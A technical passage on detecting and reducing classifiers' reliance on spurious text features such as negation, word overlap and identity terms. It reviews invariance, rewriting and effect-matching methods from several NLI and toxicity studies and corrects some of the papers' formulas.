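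The training example contains no information about z₂, and the model without s ignores z₂. The model with s uses z₂ indirectly, because z₁ + s = 2z₁ + αz₂. If α = 2, this is the correct rule. For a test example with z₁ = z₂ = 1, the target is 4, the model with s predicts 4, and the model without s predicts 2. If α = −1, the model with s predicts 1, which is worse than the prediction without s. Removing s therefore increases the error if α is between 0 and 4 and reduces it outside that range.

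Khani and Liang prove that removing s can raise or lower the error, depending on the core features, even when the data are balanced so that the target is independent of s in both training and test. A model trained on balanced data may still give s some weight because the core features are weak in some examples, and fitting those examples without s would take large weights. If s happens to agree with the target mostly in those examples, using s gives a smaller sum of squared weights.

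Removing one spurious feature can also increase reliance on another. Suppose that y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃, with two spurious features, s₁ = z₁ − 3z₂ and s₂ = z₁ − 3z₃. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and the other core features at zero, so s₁ and s₂ are both 1 and y is 2. The model that fits this example with the smallest weights has a weight of 2/3 on each of z₁, s₁ and s₂. Without s₂, the weights on z₁ and s₁ both rise to 1. Because s₁ contains −3z₂, the implied weight on z₂ falls from −2 to −3, further from its correct value of 2. A developer who removes one feature should therefore check the others again.

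Khani and Liang also tested removal on Wikipedia comments that mention one of 17 identity terms. They trained a linear classifier on 500 labelled comments, with the terms either left in or replaced by a placeholder, and repeated this 50 times. Removing the terms lowered accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%. But when they counted a comment as correct only if the prediction was right for every possible identity term, the classifier trained with the terms scored 74.9%, while the one trained without them still scored 89.0%.

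Although the average change was small, accuracy on toxic comments that mention "gay" fell by 40 percentage points, and accuracy on non-toxic comments with the word rose by 19. Some of the lost accuracy was unavoidable, because some comments are insults only with a particular term. Some was probably not a real loss, because annotators had labelled harmless statements such as "username is gay" as toxic. The training set was also very small. In a test with digit images, the difference between models with and without the spurious feature shrank as the training data grew, so a developer with hundreds of thousands of examples should expect a smaller effect from this cause.

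## Testing what the classifier does with the feature

A developer can find out how a classifier uses a feature only by looking at its predictions on suitable texts, and the choice of texts depends on the feature. A good NLI classifier gives the same answer with and without "!!", so a developer can test whether a classifier ignores the marks by adding them. Deleting "not" can't show whether a classifier overuses the word, because even a good classifier's answer often changes when "not" is removed.

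### Changing an irrelevant feature

For an irrelevant feature, the tester takes texts that played no part in training, adds or removes the feature, and counts how often the predicted label changes. Suppose that adding "!!" to 400 hypotheses changes 12 predictions, a rate of 3%. Wilson's formula gives an interval for the true rate, with p as the observed rate, n as the number of texts and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

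[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n).

Here the interval runs from 1.7% to 5.2%. If no prediction had changed, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.95%.

The direction of the changes matters as much as their number. If "!!" had no effect on the overall share of "neutral" predictions, about as many predictions would change to "neutral" as away from it. If 11 of the 12 changed to "neutral" and one changed away from it, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The 3% also understates the effect, because a hypothesis that the classifier already labels "neutral" cannot change to "neutral". If a third of the 400 were already labeled "neutral", the rate of change to "neutral" among the rest would be 11 in 267, or 4.1%.

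Repeating the test with another harmless edit, such as an extra full stop, helps show whether the classifier is sensitive to "!!" in particular. If that edit changes just as many predictions, the classifier is probably unstable near its decision boundaries instead. As with the penalties, the tester should report accuracy alongside the rate of changed predictions.

### Why the same test misleads for negation

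Suppose that a tester deletes "not" from 100 contradictions and that the correct label changes in 80 of them. Three classifiers would give these results:

| Classifier | Predictions that change | Correct before deletion | Correct after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Predicts "contradiction" exactly when "not" is present | 100 | 100 | At most 80 |
| Ignores "not" and predicts "contradiction" both times | 0 | 100 | 20 |

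A tester who wanted as few changes as possible would choose the classifier that ignores "not", the worst of the three. Relabelling the edited texts reveals that classifier's errors, but the classifier that uses the shortcut may still get 180 of the 200 texts right. All of the original texts are contradictions, so the shortcut gives the correct label for every one.

Joshi and colleagues explain the problem in terms of necessity and sufficiency. Changing a feature shows whether it is necessary for the prediction, and "not" often should be. The fault to test for is sufficiency, where "not" produces "contradiction" regardless of the rest of the sentence.

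### Holding the feature fixed

To test for sufficiency, the tester keeps the feature in every example and varies the context so that the correct label changes. For the premise "I love dogs", the hypotheses "I don't love dogs", "I don't love cats" and "I don't love dog-haters" all contain a negation but have three different labels. A classifier that predicts contradiction for every hypothesis with a negation gets only the first one right. Over many such examples, its accuracy would be high on contradictions and low on the other two labels.

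Judging robustness requires accuracy on both entailed and non-entailed pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava applied the erasure method LEACE to BERT and tested it on HANS, a challenge set where every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. Accuracy on the three kinds of non-entailed pairs rose from 1–10% to 34–50%, but accuracy on entailed pairs fell from near 100% to about 72%, and accuracy on MultiNLI fell by about 15 percentage points. Part of the apparent gain in robustness may have come from predicting "entailment" less often.

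The fixed-feature test also has a weakness, because its errors can have more than one cause. Changing the label while keeping "not" requires changing something else in the text, such as "good" to "bad". The classifier then has to handle "not bad", and that new combination may cause the error. A classifier that mislabels "I don't love dog-haters" may rely too much on negation, or it may fail to infer how somebody who loves dogs would feel about people who hate them.

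Joshi and colleagues give two reasons a classifier may neglect the context. The feature may have been confounded with the label in training, so ignoring the context usually gave the right label. Or the classifier may never have learned how the feature combines with other words, which can happen even without confounding. Either reason could explain a low score on a fixed-feature test.

### Two tests of word overlap

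Joshi and colleagues showed how much the choice of context matters by training two models on MultiNLI in the ordinary way and testing both on two sets of pairs with high word overlap. The sets were HANS and the part of MultiNLI's development data in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise.

| Model | Test set | Accuracy on entailed pairs | Accuracy on non-entailed pairs | Gap |
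|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | HANS | 99.2% | 12.9% | 86.3 |
| BERT-base | MultiNLI, high overlap | 96.4% | 82.5% | 13.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | HANS | 99.9% | 56.2% | 43.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | MultiNLI, high overlap | 97.1% | 93.6% | 3.5 |

RoBERTa-large appears to have a serious problem with word overlap when tested on HANS, but hardly any when tested on the MultiNLI pairs. Joshi and colleagues attribute the difference to constructions that are common in HANS but rare in MultiNLI, such as the passive ("The senators were helped by the managers") and adverbs of probability ("Probably the artists saw the authors"). The gap on HANS therefore reflects both reliance on overlap and unfamiliar grammar.

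Unfamiliar grammar cannot be the whole explanation, though. HANS counts both "neutral" and "contradiction" as non-entailment, so a model that guessed evenly among the three labels would get about 67% of the non-entailed pairs right. BERT got 12.9%, because it predicted "entailment" almost every time. When BERT cannot interpret a construction, it seems to fall back on overlap, or on something else that the HANS sentences share, such as their short and simple form. HANS is good at revealing this fallback, but its scores do not measure how often ordinary text triggers it.

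The MultiNLI figures may also be too favourable. An 80% threshold allows a hypothesis to contain a word that is missing from the premise, and a new word is a clue that the entailment fails. If the development data resemble the training data, a model can also get many of these pairs right by using the negation shortcut that McCoy and colleagues noticed.

Results for the separate parts of HANS support the point about grammar. In its non-entailed pairs, the hypothesis either reuses the premise's words in any order, copies an unbroken stretch of the premise (as when "The judge near the actor danced" is paired with "The actor danced"), or copies a whole clause. Ravuru and Srivastava found that RoBERTa-base, after ordinary training, got 80.5% of the first kind right, 30.2% of the second and 40.7% of the third. The overlap is complete in all three, so overlap alone cannot explain the differences.

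The same results show why one training run is not enough to judge the remedy. BERT's accuracy on reordered words averaged 9.5% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points. After training with a product of experts and group weights, the average was 55.5% and the standard deviation 18.5 points. Two developers who each trained one model could easily reach opposite conclusions about how well it works.

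A better design would vary the overlap and the construction separately. The premise "The actor was paid by the judge" entails neither "The actor paid the judge", which has high overlap with it, nor "The performer gave money to the magistrate", which has low overlap. If the classifier gets only the first pair wrong, overlap is the likely cause, and if it gets both wrong, the passive is probably the cause. The low-overlap pair also requires the classifier to recognize synonyms, so the tester should include entailed pairs with the same substitutions.

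### What a probe can show

A probe measures whether a feature can be read from the representation, not whether the classifier uses it. Suppose a representation has two coordinates, one for sentiment and one for the presence of "!!", and the last layer gives them weights of 1 and 0. A probe can detect "!!" perfectly, yet adding it to a text never changes the prediction.

For a necessary feature, a successful probe is even less informative, because the composite features in a good classifier also reveal it. A failed linear probe is also weak evidence, because later layers may still recover the feature. So the tests on predictions are needed whether or not the probe succeeds.

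### Rewriting a text so that its label survives

Another way to test a necessary feature is to remove it by rewording the text without changing the correct label, for example by replacing "will not grow" with "will stay flat". If the classifier's probability for "contradiction" falls sharply, the classifier probably relied on the negation word.

UNMASK, a system Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026, automates this test. GPT-4o reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that checks for the pattern in any text. For NLI, this produced 625 candidates. After removing duplicates and faulty code, the system kept the patterns that predicted a label in one part of a 5,000-example sample and again in a held-out part. It then passed the ten highest-scoring patterns to the next stage.

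The system then screens each feature on examples that contradict the shortcut. For negation, these are non-contradiction pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis. The system compares how often the classifier calls these pairs contradictions with how often it does so for non-contradictions without a negation word. This fixed-feature test on natural examples has the weakness described above, because pairs that contradict a shortcut may simply be harder. All ten features passed the screening on both BERT and RoBERTa.

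In the last stage, GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the feature while keeping the label, and another language model labels the results without seeing the intended answer. A feature counts as exploited if its removal lowers the probability of the associated label by more than three percentage points on average, with a p-value below 0.01. Nine features met this standard for BERT and six for RoBERTa, with the same verdicts in all three training runs. These are five of the ten, with the average change for BERT:

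| Feature | Label it predicts | Pairs tested | Change in probability (points) | Exploited by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half of the words shared | Entailment | 188 | −13.2 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| "There", "is", "was" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 78 | −6.8 | BERT only |
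| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

Ravuru and Srivastava use the last row to argue that a model does not necessarily exploit a strong correlation in the data. That is true in general, but this feature is a poor example. Its average effect is almost as large as that of negation, and the main difference is that it was tested on 27 pairs, while negation was tested on 421. Ravuru and Srivastava put the chance of detecting an effect of this size at 34%, and at their own threshold of 0.01 it would be below 20%. Raising it to 80% would take around 120 pairs. The result should therefore be treated as inconclusive.

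Small samples also weaken the claim that RoBERTa is "immune" to the three features that only BERT exploited. The evidence for immunity is good for the feature in the fourth row, where RoBERTa's average change was close to zero. For the other two features, with 75 and 47 pairs, the probability fell on average, but not by enough to rule out chance.

Rewriting errors can create an apparent effect where there is none. In the human check, one in ten accepted NLI rewrites was borderline. If the label had really changed in all of these, a perfect classifier would lower its probability for the original label from about 1 to about 0 on those pairs. The average change across all pairs would then be −10 points, larger in size than five of the ten reported effects. The actual drifts were milder, so the bias is probably smaller, but a tester should have people relabel the pairs with the largest drops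 before attributing those drops to the classifier.

When several suspected features occur together, the rewriting also removes them together, so the measured change is the effect of the whole edit.

As a control, they applied the method to words such as "excellent" and "terrible" in film reviews. It found no exploited features among the five it could test on SST-2, a collection of short review sentences, or the eight on IMDb, and the average changes were below one percentage point. This is some evidence that the method doesn't raise false alarms, though it comes from a single training run. The classifier may still use "excellent", because a rewrite that removes the word but keeps the review positive has to leave or add other praise, and a good classifier will respond to that praise in the same way.

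On CivilComments, removing derogatory words such as "idiot" had the largest effect, lowering BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by about 67 points. Most people would want a toxicity classifier to consider insults. The rewriting test can show that a classifier depends on certain wording, but the developer still has to decide whether it should.

### When two tests disagree about a remedy

Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT with several remedies, then repeated the rewriting test on held-out pairs. Refitting the last layer on balanced groups reduced the average change in probability by 62%. A product of experts reduced it by 52%, but that figure varied widely between runs. By this measure, refitting was at least as good as the product of experts.

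The product of experts did better than refitting on the fixed-feature tests. It clearly raised BERT's accuracy on HANS, while refitting did not. When the researchers divided MultiNLI by label and negation, accuracy on the worst group was 62.1% after ordinary training, 71.3% with a product of experts and 37.9% after refitting.

One possible reason is that refitting made the classifier less confident in general. Its probabilities would then move less after any edit, even if it depended on the same features as before. Comparing changes in the predicted label as well as in the probability would help check this. The worst group, neutral pairs with a negation, has only 87 examples, so an accuracy of 62% has a margin of about ten points either way, but the fall to 37.9% is too large to be due to the small sample alone.

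### Context that should not matter

With large language models, the suspected feature is often in the text around the question. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) tested whether an extra sentence changes a model's choice of pronoun. They used five open models, all with fewer than 25 billion parameters. The models had to fill the blank with "he" or "she" in sentences such as "The technician told the customer BLANK could pay in cash". Nothing in that sentence indicates the customer's gender.

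In other prompts, they first put a sentence about the technician, either "The technician told the customer she had finished the repair" or the same sentence with "he". The technician's gender is no evidence about the customer's, so in principle the model's choice should not change. As a control, they used unrelated openings such as "The sky is blue". They used 360 sentences and collected at least 200 answers for each setting.

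The first pronoun had a large effect, and all five models tended to repeat it. In most of them, it predicted the choice better than any other feature of the prompt, including how strongly people associate the role with women. Four models' choices correlated with those stereotypes, but adding the extra sentence mostly removed the correlations. The unrelated openings usually had a smaller effect, except in Llama 3.1 8B, where adding any sentence seems to have mattered about as much as the pronoun in it.

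These results count as a failure of invariance only if the added sentence is irrelevant to the correct answer. Kumar and colleagues argue from linguistic theory that it is, but they did not ask people to fill in the blanks, which they list as a limitation. A human baseline could matter because a writer who has just used "she" for the technician may choose "he" for the customer to avoid confusion. The first pronoun would then help predict how people complete the sentence, although the models mostly repeated that pronoun instead of switching.

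The models also often misidentified the person the blank referred to. Given the two people as options, they chose the right one between 45% and 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A model that links the blank to the technician is right to repeat the technician's pronoun, and training it to ignore earlier pronouns would not correct the mistaken link. Repeating the analysis on only the sentences where the model identifies the right person would separate this error from wrongly repeating an earlier pronoun.

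Kumar and colleagues report that in 19% to 52% of sentence pairs, depending on the model, the dependence on context goes beyond simple repetition. They present two sentences in both orders, compare how strongly the pronouns agree in each order, and subtract any shift in how often each sentence gets "she". There is a problem with the formula they print. It calculates agreement by multiplying the averages of the two pronouns, a and b, which lie between −1 and 1. But for such numbers

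|a₁b₁ − a₂b₂| ≤ |a₁ − a₂| + |b₁ − b₂|,

so the result could never be positive. They presumably used the joint frequencies of the two pronouns, as the standard definition requires, but the percentages are hard to interpret without knowing this.

The order of the options in the prompt is a clearer example of an irrelevant feature, since listing "he" before "she" cannot change who the customer is, but it also affected the models. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, more than a quarter of the pairs showed the extra dependence when the masculine pronoun came first, compared with 3% when the feminine pronoun came first.

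### Sentence patterns tied to a subject

A feature can also be abstract, such as the grammatical pattern of a question. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied whether language models associate such patterns with a subject area. For example, a model should answer "France" to "Where is Paris located?" If it gives the same answer to "Where is Paris undefined?" or "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which have the same sequence of parts of speech, it may be responding to the pattern rather than the meaning.

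They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on 21,606 statements of fact, using a different sentence pattern for each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a book's genre. They then tested the models with the usual pattern and with one from another subject. These are the shares of answers that matched the original fact for the largest model, with 13 billion parameters:

| Wording | Usual pattern | Pattern from another subject |
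|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The antonym test keeps the pattern and changes the meaning, so the high score in that row is a bad sign. But the sequence of parts of speech does not seem to be enough to produce the answer, because random words in the same pattern mostly failed to produce it. The antonym prompts keep many of the original words, so the model may have learned to respond to particular words or phrases instead.

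The drop with another subject's pattern is also hard to interpret. Shaib and colleagues worded every pattern neutrally, along the lines of "X has a relationship with Y", to avoid giving away the subject. Such a sentence has many true completions, and in the training data only the pattern and its wording indicated which kind of fact was wanted. A model that learned to choose between completions by using the pattern was therefore using information about the expected answer, but the test treats the pattern as irrelevant.

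They also tested models they had not trained, using sentiment and NLI questions. Since they could not always know which patterns a model had seen with which task, they counted a prompt as "in-domain" if the model answered its original wording correctly and as "cross-domain" if it did not. When they replaced words with synonyms in the sentiment prompts, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.85 in-domain and 0.48 cross-domain, and GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36. On the NLI prompts, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.61 and 0.46.

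This way of sorting prompts can create a drop by itself. Suppose half of the prompts are easy, with a 90% chance of a correct answer, and half are hard, with a 30% chance, for reasons that have nothing to do with the training data. Of the prompts the model answers correctly, 75% are easy, so its expected score on their synonym versions is 0.75. Of those it gets wrong, only 12.5% are easy, so the expected score is 0.375. The difference is about as large as that for OLMo-2-7B on sentiment. To avoid this, a tester would have to sort the prompts by the patterns in the training data, which is possible for OLMo-2 because its developers have published that data. Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they could not confirm that these models had trained on the tasks.

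### From symptoms to causes

| Symptom | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Adding "!!" changes predictions, mostly to "neutral" | The classifier relies on the marks | Measure the rate among texts not already called neutral, then repeat after a remedy |
| Adding "!!" changes predictions in all directions | Many predictions are close to a decision boundary | Try another harmless edit and compare the rates |
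| Deleting "not" hardly ever changes a prediction | The classifier ignores negation, perhaps because of a remedy | Relabel the edited texts and measure accuracy on them |
| Accuracy is low on non-entailed pairs with high overlap, whatever their grammar | The classifier relies on overlap | Test the same constructions with low overlap |
| Accuracy is low for only a few constructions | The constructions are rare in the training data | Count them there, and test them with and without the feature |
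| A remedy raises accuracy on non-entailed pairs and lowers it on entailed ones | The classifier now predicts "entailment" less often in general | Compare the overall shares of predicted and correct labels |
| A probe finds the feature, but the predictions pass the tests | The classifier stores the feature without using it, or uses it correctly | Test more contexts before trying to erase anything |
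| A rewrite that should keep the label lowers its probability | The classifier depends on the wording, or the rewrite changed the label | Have people relabel the pairs with the largest drops |
| Extra context changes a language model's answer | The model uses irrelevant text, has misread the question, or the text is relevant after all | Ask people the same question with and without the context |

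## Training when the label depends on the feature

None of the three assumptions fits a feature such as negation, so the developer needs a different aim. Changing the feature should change the prediction as much as it changes the correct label, and in the same contexts. A good NLI classifier should change its answer when someone deletes the "not" from "The differential will not grow", but keep its answer when the deleted "not" was inside a quotation that doesn't affect the label.

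### Matching the feature's effect

Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, pursue part of this aim with a training penalty. One of their examples is a film review that contains a score such as "8/10". A classifier that relies too much on the score can misread a hostile review, but the score is useful evidence when the rest of the review is ambiguous.

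They define the effect of a feature as the average change in the label when somebody adds the feature and leaves the rest of the text, r, alone. If the label is 1 or 0, the effect is

τ = E[Y | r, do(S = 1)] − E[Y | r, do(S = 0)], averaged over r.

Training then minimises the task loss plus

λ (f(r, 1) − f(r, 0) − τ)²,

where f(r, s) is the predicted probability of label 1 when the feature has the value s. If τ is zero, this is the pair loss with a squared distance, so full invariance is the special case of a feature that has no effect.

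In their experiments, Bansal and Sharma used a variant that adds edited texts to the training data. A program adds or removes the feature and randomly changes some labels so that they shift by τ on average. Let p₂ be the share of label 0 among texts without the feature, and p₁ the share of label 1 among texts with it. For a positive τ, when the program adds the feature, it changes a fraction τ/p₂ of the zeros to ones. When it removes the feature, it should change a fraction τ/p₁ of the ones to zeros. The paper's appendix gives τ/p₂ in both cases, which is wrong unless p₁ = p₂. With p₁ = 0.5, p₂ = 0.9 and τ = 0.3, that formula would change a third of the ones instead of 60%.

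### Estimating the effect

The obvious estimate comes from training a classifier g in the ordinary way and averaging g(r, 1) − g(r, 0). But if g has learned the spurious correlation, the estimate includes it. Bansal and Sharma therefore add a correction based on the errors that g makes:

τ̂ = average of [g(r, 1) − g(r, 0)] + average of [α(r, s) · (y − g(r, s))].

The weight α is 1/p(r) for a text with the feature and −1/(1 − p(r)) for a text without it, where p(r) is the chance that a text like r contains the feature. Errors therefore count most on texts that have the feature when similar texts usually lack it, or lack it when similar texts usually have it.

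Suppose that half of all reviews are favourable, that 90% of the favourable ones and 10% of the others contain a high score, and that the score has no effect on the label. A classifier that looks only at the score gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 when a review contains a high score and 0.1 when it doesn't, so the first term is 0.8. The two common combinations, favourable with a high score and unfavourable without one, each add 0.05 to the correction, and the two rare ones each subtract 0.45. The correction is therefore −0.8, and the estimate equals the true effect of zero.

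In text, p(r) is often close to 0 or 1, and dividing by a poor estimate of it produces wild weights. Bansal and Sharma avoid the division by training a network to output α directly, using the loss

E[ α(r, s)² − 2(α(r, 1) − α(r, 0)) ].

For a given r, this is smallest when α(r, 1) = 1/p(r) and α(r, 0) = −1/(1 − p(r)), so the network learns the same weights without first estimating p(r). They call this the Riesz estimator, after the theorem that justifies it.

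One test of the estimators added an artificial token with a known effect to comments from CivilComments. When the true effect was 0.5 and 5% of texts broke the usual pairing of token and content, the average error with BERT was 0.17 for the uncorrected estimate, 0.31 for the one that divides by p(r), and 0.02 for the Riesz estimator. With DistilBERT and only 1% of texts breaking the pairing, the Riesz error was 0.16, barely below the 0.17 of the uncorrected estimate, because no estimator can do well when nearly every text follows the usual pairing.

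### What effect matching achieves

Bansal and Sharma then trained classifiers on 1,354 IMDb reviews in which a high score predicted the label with 90% accuracy. The test data had a similar correlation. These are the results for BERT, in per cent:

| Training | Accuracy on negative reviews with a high score | Overall accuracy | Average over the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.8 | 89.0 | 56.3 |
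| Effect set to zero | 33.3 | 89.3 | 68.0 |
| Riesz estimate (0.53) | 15.3 | 89.4 | 63.4 |
| Estimate that divides by p(r) (0.45) | 39.2 | 88.8 | 71.2 |
| Subsampling | 65.1 | 77.5 | 74.2 |
| Score deleted from the text | 79.4 | 78.7 | 76.8 |

The four groups are the combinations of label and feature, so the last column approximates accuracy where the score no longer predicts the label. Effect matching improved on ordinary training by this measure without lowering overall accuracy, while deleting the score lowered overall accuracy by ten points. But assuming a zero effect worked at least as well as using the Riesz estimate. On comments in which the feature was the word "kill", using the Riesz estimate rather than a zero effect helped only slightly, with accuracy of 79.7% overall and 66.3% on average over the groups, compared with 78.9% and 65.9%.

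A poor estimate can make a classifier worse. For "kill", the Riesz estimate was 0.16 and the one that divides by p(r) was 0.36. With ordinary training, the classifier correctly labeled 5.8% of the non-toxic comments containing the word. Training with the Riesz estimate raised this to 10.1%, and training with the higher estimate lowered it to zero. On the comments with the artificial token, the poor estimate produced a classifier that used only the token. No other method exceeded its overall accuracy of 87.9%, so a developer who checked only that figure would have chosen it.

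The estimate also reflects the recorded labels, which may be biased. In CivilComments, Bansal and Sharma estimated an effect of 0.22 for "gay" and 0.15 for "racist". They say the figure for "gay" may reflect annotator bias, which a classifier trained to match that figure would learn. In such a case, the developer can set τ to zero, as they suggest for fairness.

### One average for opposite effects

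The penalty compares every text with the same average τ, although a feature's effect can vary between texts. Adding "8/10" should matter in an ambiguous review and hardly at all in a plainly hostile one. The variant with edited texts has the same weakness. If the effect is 0.53 and about 90% of reviews without a high score are negative, the program would relabel about 58% of those negative reviews, chosen at random, as positive after inserting a high score. Bansal and Sharma limited the damage by giving the edited texts a tenth of the usual weight.

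The problem is worse for negation, because its effects can cancel. Suppose hypotheses are split evenly among the three NLI labels, and we negate all of them. Entailments become contradictions, contradictions become entailments (at least when the premise rules the hypothesis out), and neutral pairs stay neutral. The effects on the label "contradiction" are +1, −1 and 0 respectively, which average zero. A developer who trained the classifier to match this average would be training it to ignore negation. The average penalty would be (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or 0.67, for a perfect classifier and zero for one that ignored "not".

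Their test with the artificial token could not reveal this problem because they generated the labels so that the token had the same effect in every comment. A developer who suspects that a feature has opposite effects in different texts can estimate τ separately for each recognisable kind of text. For negation, this means grouping texts by their label before the edit, which amounts to relabelling the edited pairs.

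### Weighting features by necessity and sufficiency

*Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* trains a classifier without naming the feature. It first fine-tunes BERT with a penalty on correlations between the numbers in the last layer, usually 128 of them, so that each should carry separate information. It then freezes the network and refits the final classifier. For each number, it compares the probability of the correct label with and without that number, and adds a loss term that should favour numbers both necessary and sufficient for the label. It also gives more weight to the kinds of examples that the first classifier got wrong.

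On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy rose from 67.9% to 75.2%, while average accuracy fell by 1.7 points. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose from 57.4% to 70.7%, while average accuracy fell by 2.6 points. Each result comes from a single run. On restaurant reviews rewritten in the styles of two authors, the full method raised worst-group accuracy from 85.0% to 88.7%. The necessity term accounts for only part of this gain, since it reached 85.8% alone and the reweighting reached 85.7% alone.

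The paper's formula is also wrong. Pearl's lower bound on the probability that a feature is both necessary and sufficient is the probability of the label with the feature minus its probability without it. The paper instead subtracts the probability of any *other* label without the feature. If removing a number lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.9 to 0.2, the correct bound is 0.7 and the printed one is 0.1. If the probability stays at 0.9, the correct bound is 0 and the printed one is 0.8. Training with the printed formula would therefore reward a classifier for predicting the correct label when any one number is missing. This may make the classifier more robust, but it makes each number less necessary, which is the opposite of what the bound is meant to measure.

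Even the correct bound would measure what the classifier's prediction depends on. A number that encodes negation can be necessary for the prediction because the classifier relies on it too much. Bansal and Sharma's estimate is about the label, so it is the better guide to how much a feature should matter.

### Counterfactually augmented data

People can supply the feature's correct effect on the label for each text. In counterfactually augmented data, crowd workers edit each text as little as possible to change its label, and the developer trains a classifier on both the original and edited texts. The developer hopes the classifier will learn from the edited words and ignore everything else.

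Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain why training on such data often disappoints. Many different edits could change the label of a text, but a worker makes only one. In their example, workers change "The book is good" to "The book is not good" and "The movie is boring" to "The movie is fascinating". A simple word-counting classifier then gives "book" and "movie" no weight, as intended. But it also gives "good" no weight, because the word now occurs once with each label.

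Joshi and He make the same point with a linear model, in which training with workers' edits does worse than ordinary training if the edits cover only a small part of what determines the label. Let a be the share of the core features' signal that is in the features the workers edit. Error is the average squared difference from a classifier that uses all the core features and no spurious ones. Ordinary training has an error of 1/6, and training with the edits has an error of (1 − a)/(2(1 + a)), which is larger when a is below one half. The paper gives a threshold of about 0.77, but its stated assumptions lead to one half.

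They then sorted the edits of SNLI by type and trained RoBERTa on 1,400 examples at a time. The columns show accuracy, in per cent, on three types of edited test examples:

| Training data | Single words replaced | Words inserted | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited SNLI | 75.2 | 74.9 | 69.3 |
| Single words replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 66.0 |
| Words inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 55.0 |
| Phrases replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 66.8 |

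Training on one type of edit helped with that type in the first two cases but often hurt with others. Unedited data prepared the classifier for changes in negation better than any of the three did. On BoolQ's yes/no questions, training on replaced words helped with every type, so whether training on one type hurts with others depends on the task. On MultiNLI, training on more types of edit improved accuracy when the amount of data was held constant.

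Adding more edits of the same few types helps little. Training on counterfactual data gave better results on MultiNLI than training on the same amount of ordinary SNLI data only when there were fewer than about 2,000 examples. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* also found no advantage over similar amounts of unedited data, and concluded that the edits have no obvious value for training if they take workers as long as writing new examples.

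The edits also strengthened both correlations in the running case. The share of hypotheses with a negation word that were contradictions rose from 52% in the original examples to 66% with the edits included. Among pairs with more than 90% word overlap, the share that were entailments rose from 66% to 77%. Inserting "not" is an easy way to turn an entailment into a contradiction, so the workers repeated the habit that had produced the negation correlation. Accuracy on MultiNLI pairs that contain a negation and are not contradictions was 63.3% after training on ordinary data and 55.7% after training on the edited data.

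Gardner and colleagues' guideline that edits should change the label about half the time applies to words already in the text, so it does not solve this problem for a newly inserted "not". The developer also has to control the labels of examples with inserted words. When negated hypotheses are 66% contradiction, 19% entailment and 14% neutral, removing the correlation would take about 99 more for every 100, 47 of them entailments and 52 neutral, which an editor could write on purpose.

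Generating the edits automatically makes it easier to vary them. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) used a language model to write sentiment examples that differ more from the original than a minimal edit does. On most test data from other sources, models trained on these examples did better than models trained on crowdsourced edits, but they did not do better on edits written by people. Sentiment is easier than NLI, where the generator has to get the relation between two sentences right. Rewriting NLI premises, as Román Jaimes did, is one way to control the labels as well.

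### Rare counterexamples

Ordinary data already contain some examples that contradict a shortcut. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, found that pretrained models are robust largely because of these examples. They counted 727 pairs in MultiNLI with high word overlap and no entailment, about 0.2% of the training data. (McCoy and colleagues counted 261, presumably with a stricter definition.) On HANS, where guessing scores 50%, a model without pretraining scored 49.1%, BERT-base 62.5% and RoBERTa-large 77.1%.

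To test the explanation, the researchers removed high-overlap counterexamples from the training data and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of examples at random. Removing the counterexamples lowered accuracy on HANS much more, even for the larger models. The researchers found the same in paraphrase identification, the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, where the shortcut is to answer "yes" when both contain the same words. The training set of question pairs has only 247 counterexamples to this shortcut. For a BERT model trained on this and related tasks together, removing counterexamples lowered accuracy on a challenge set by 7.7 points, compared with 1.6 for random removal.

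Pretraining therefore helps a model learn from a few counterexamples, but does not replace them. The model also needs enough training to learn them, since accuracy on HANS kept rising after accuracy on MultiNLI had levelled off. A developer who stops training when MultiNLI accuracy levels off may miss out on some robustness without noticing.

Training on related tasks can help somewhat. It raised BERT-base's score from 62.5% to 68.2% on HANS and from 36.1% to 45.9% on the paraphrase challenge set. RoBERTa-base gained nine points on the paraphrase set but lost about one on HANS, so the gain depends on the model and the task.

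### Skewed examples in a prompt

A language model can also learn a task from a few labelled examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. These examples can be skewed like any training set. In a 2022 experiment on this kind of learning, called in-context learning, Si and colleagues gave GPT-3 models prompts in which an irrelevant feature, such as a punctuation mark, perfectly predicted the sentiment label. The models did much better on test sentences that followed the pattern than on sentences that broke it.

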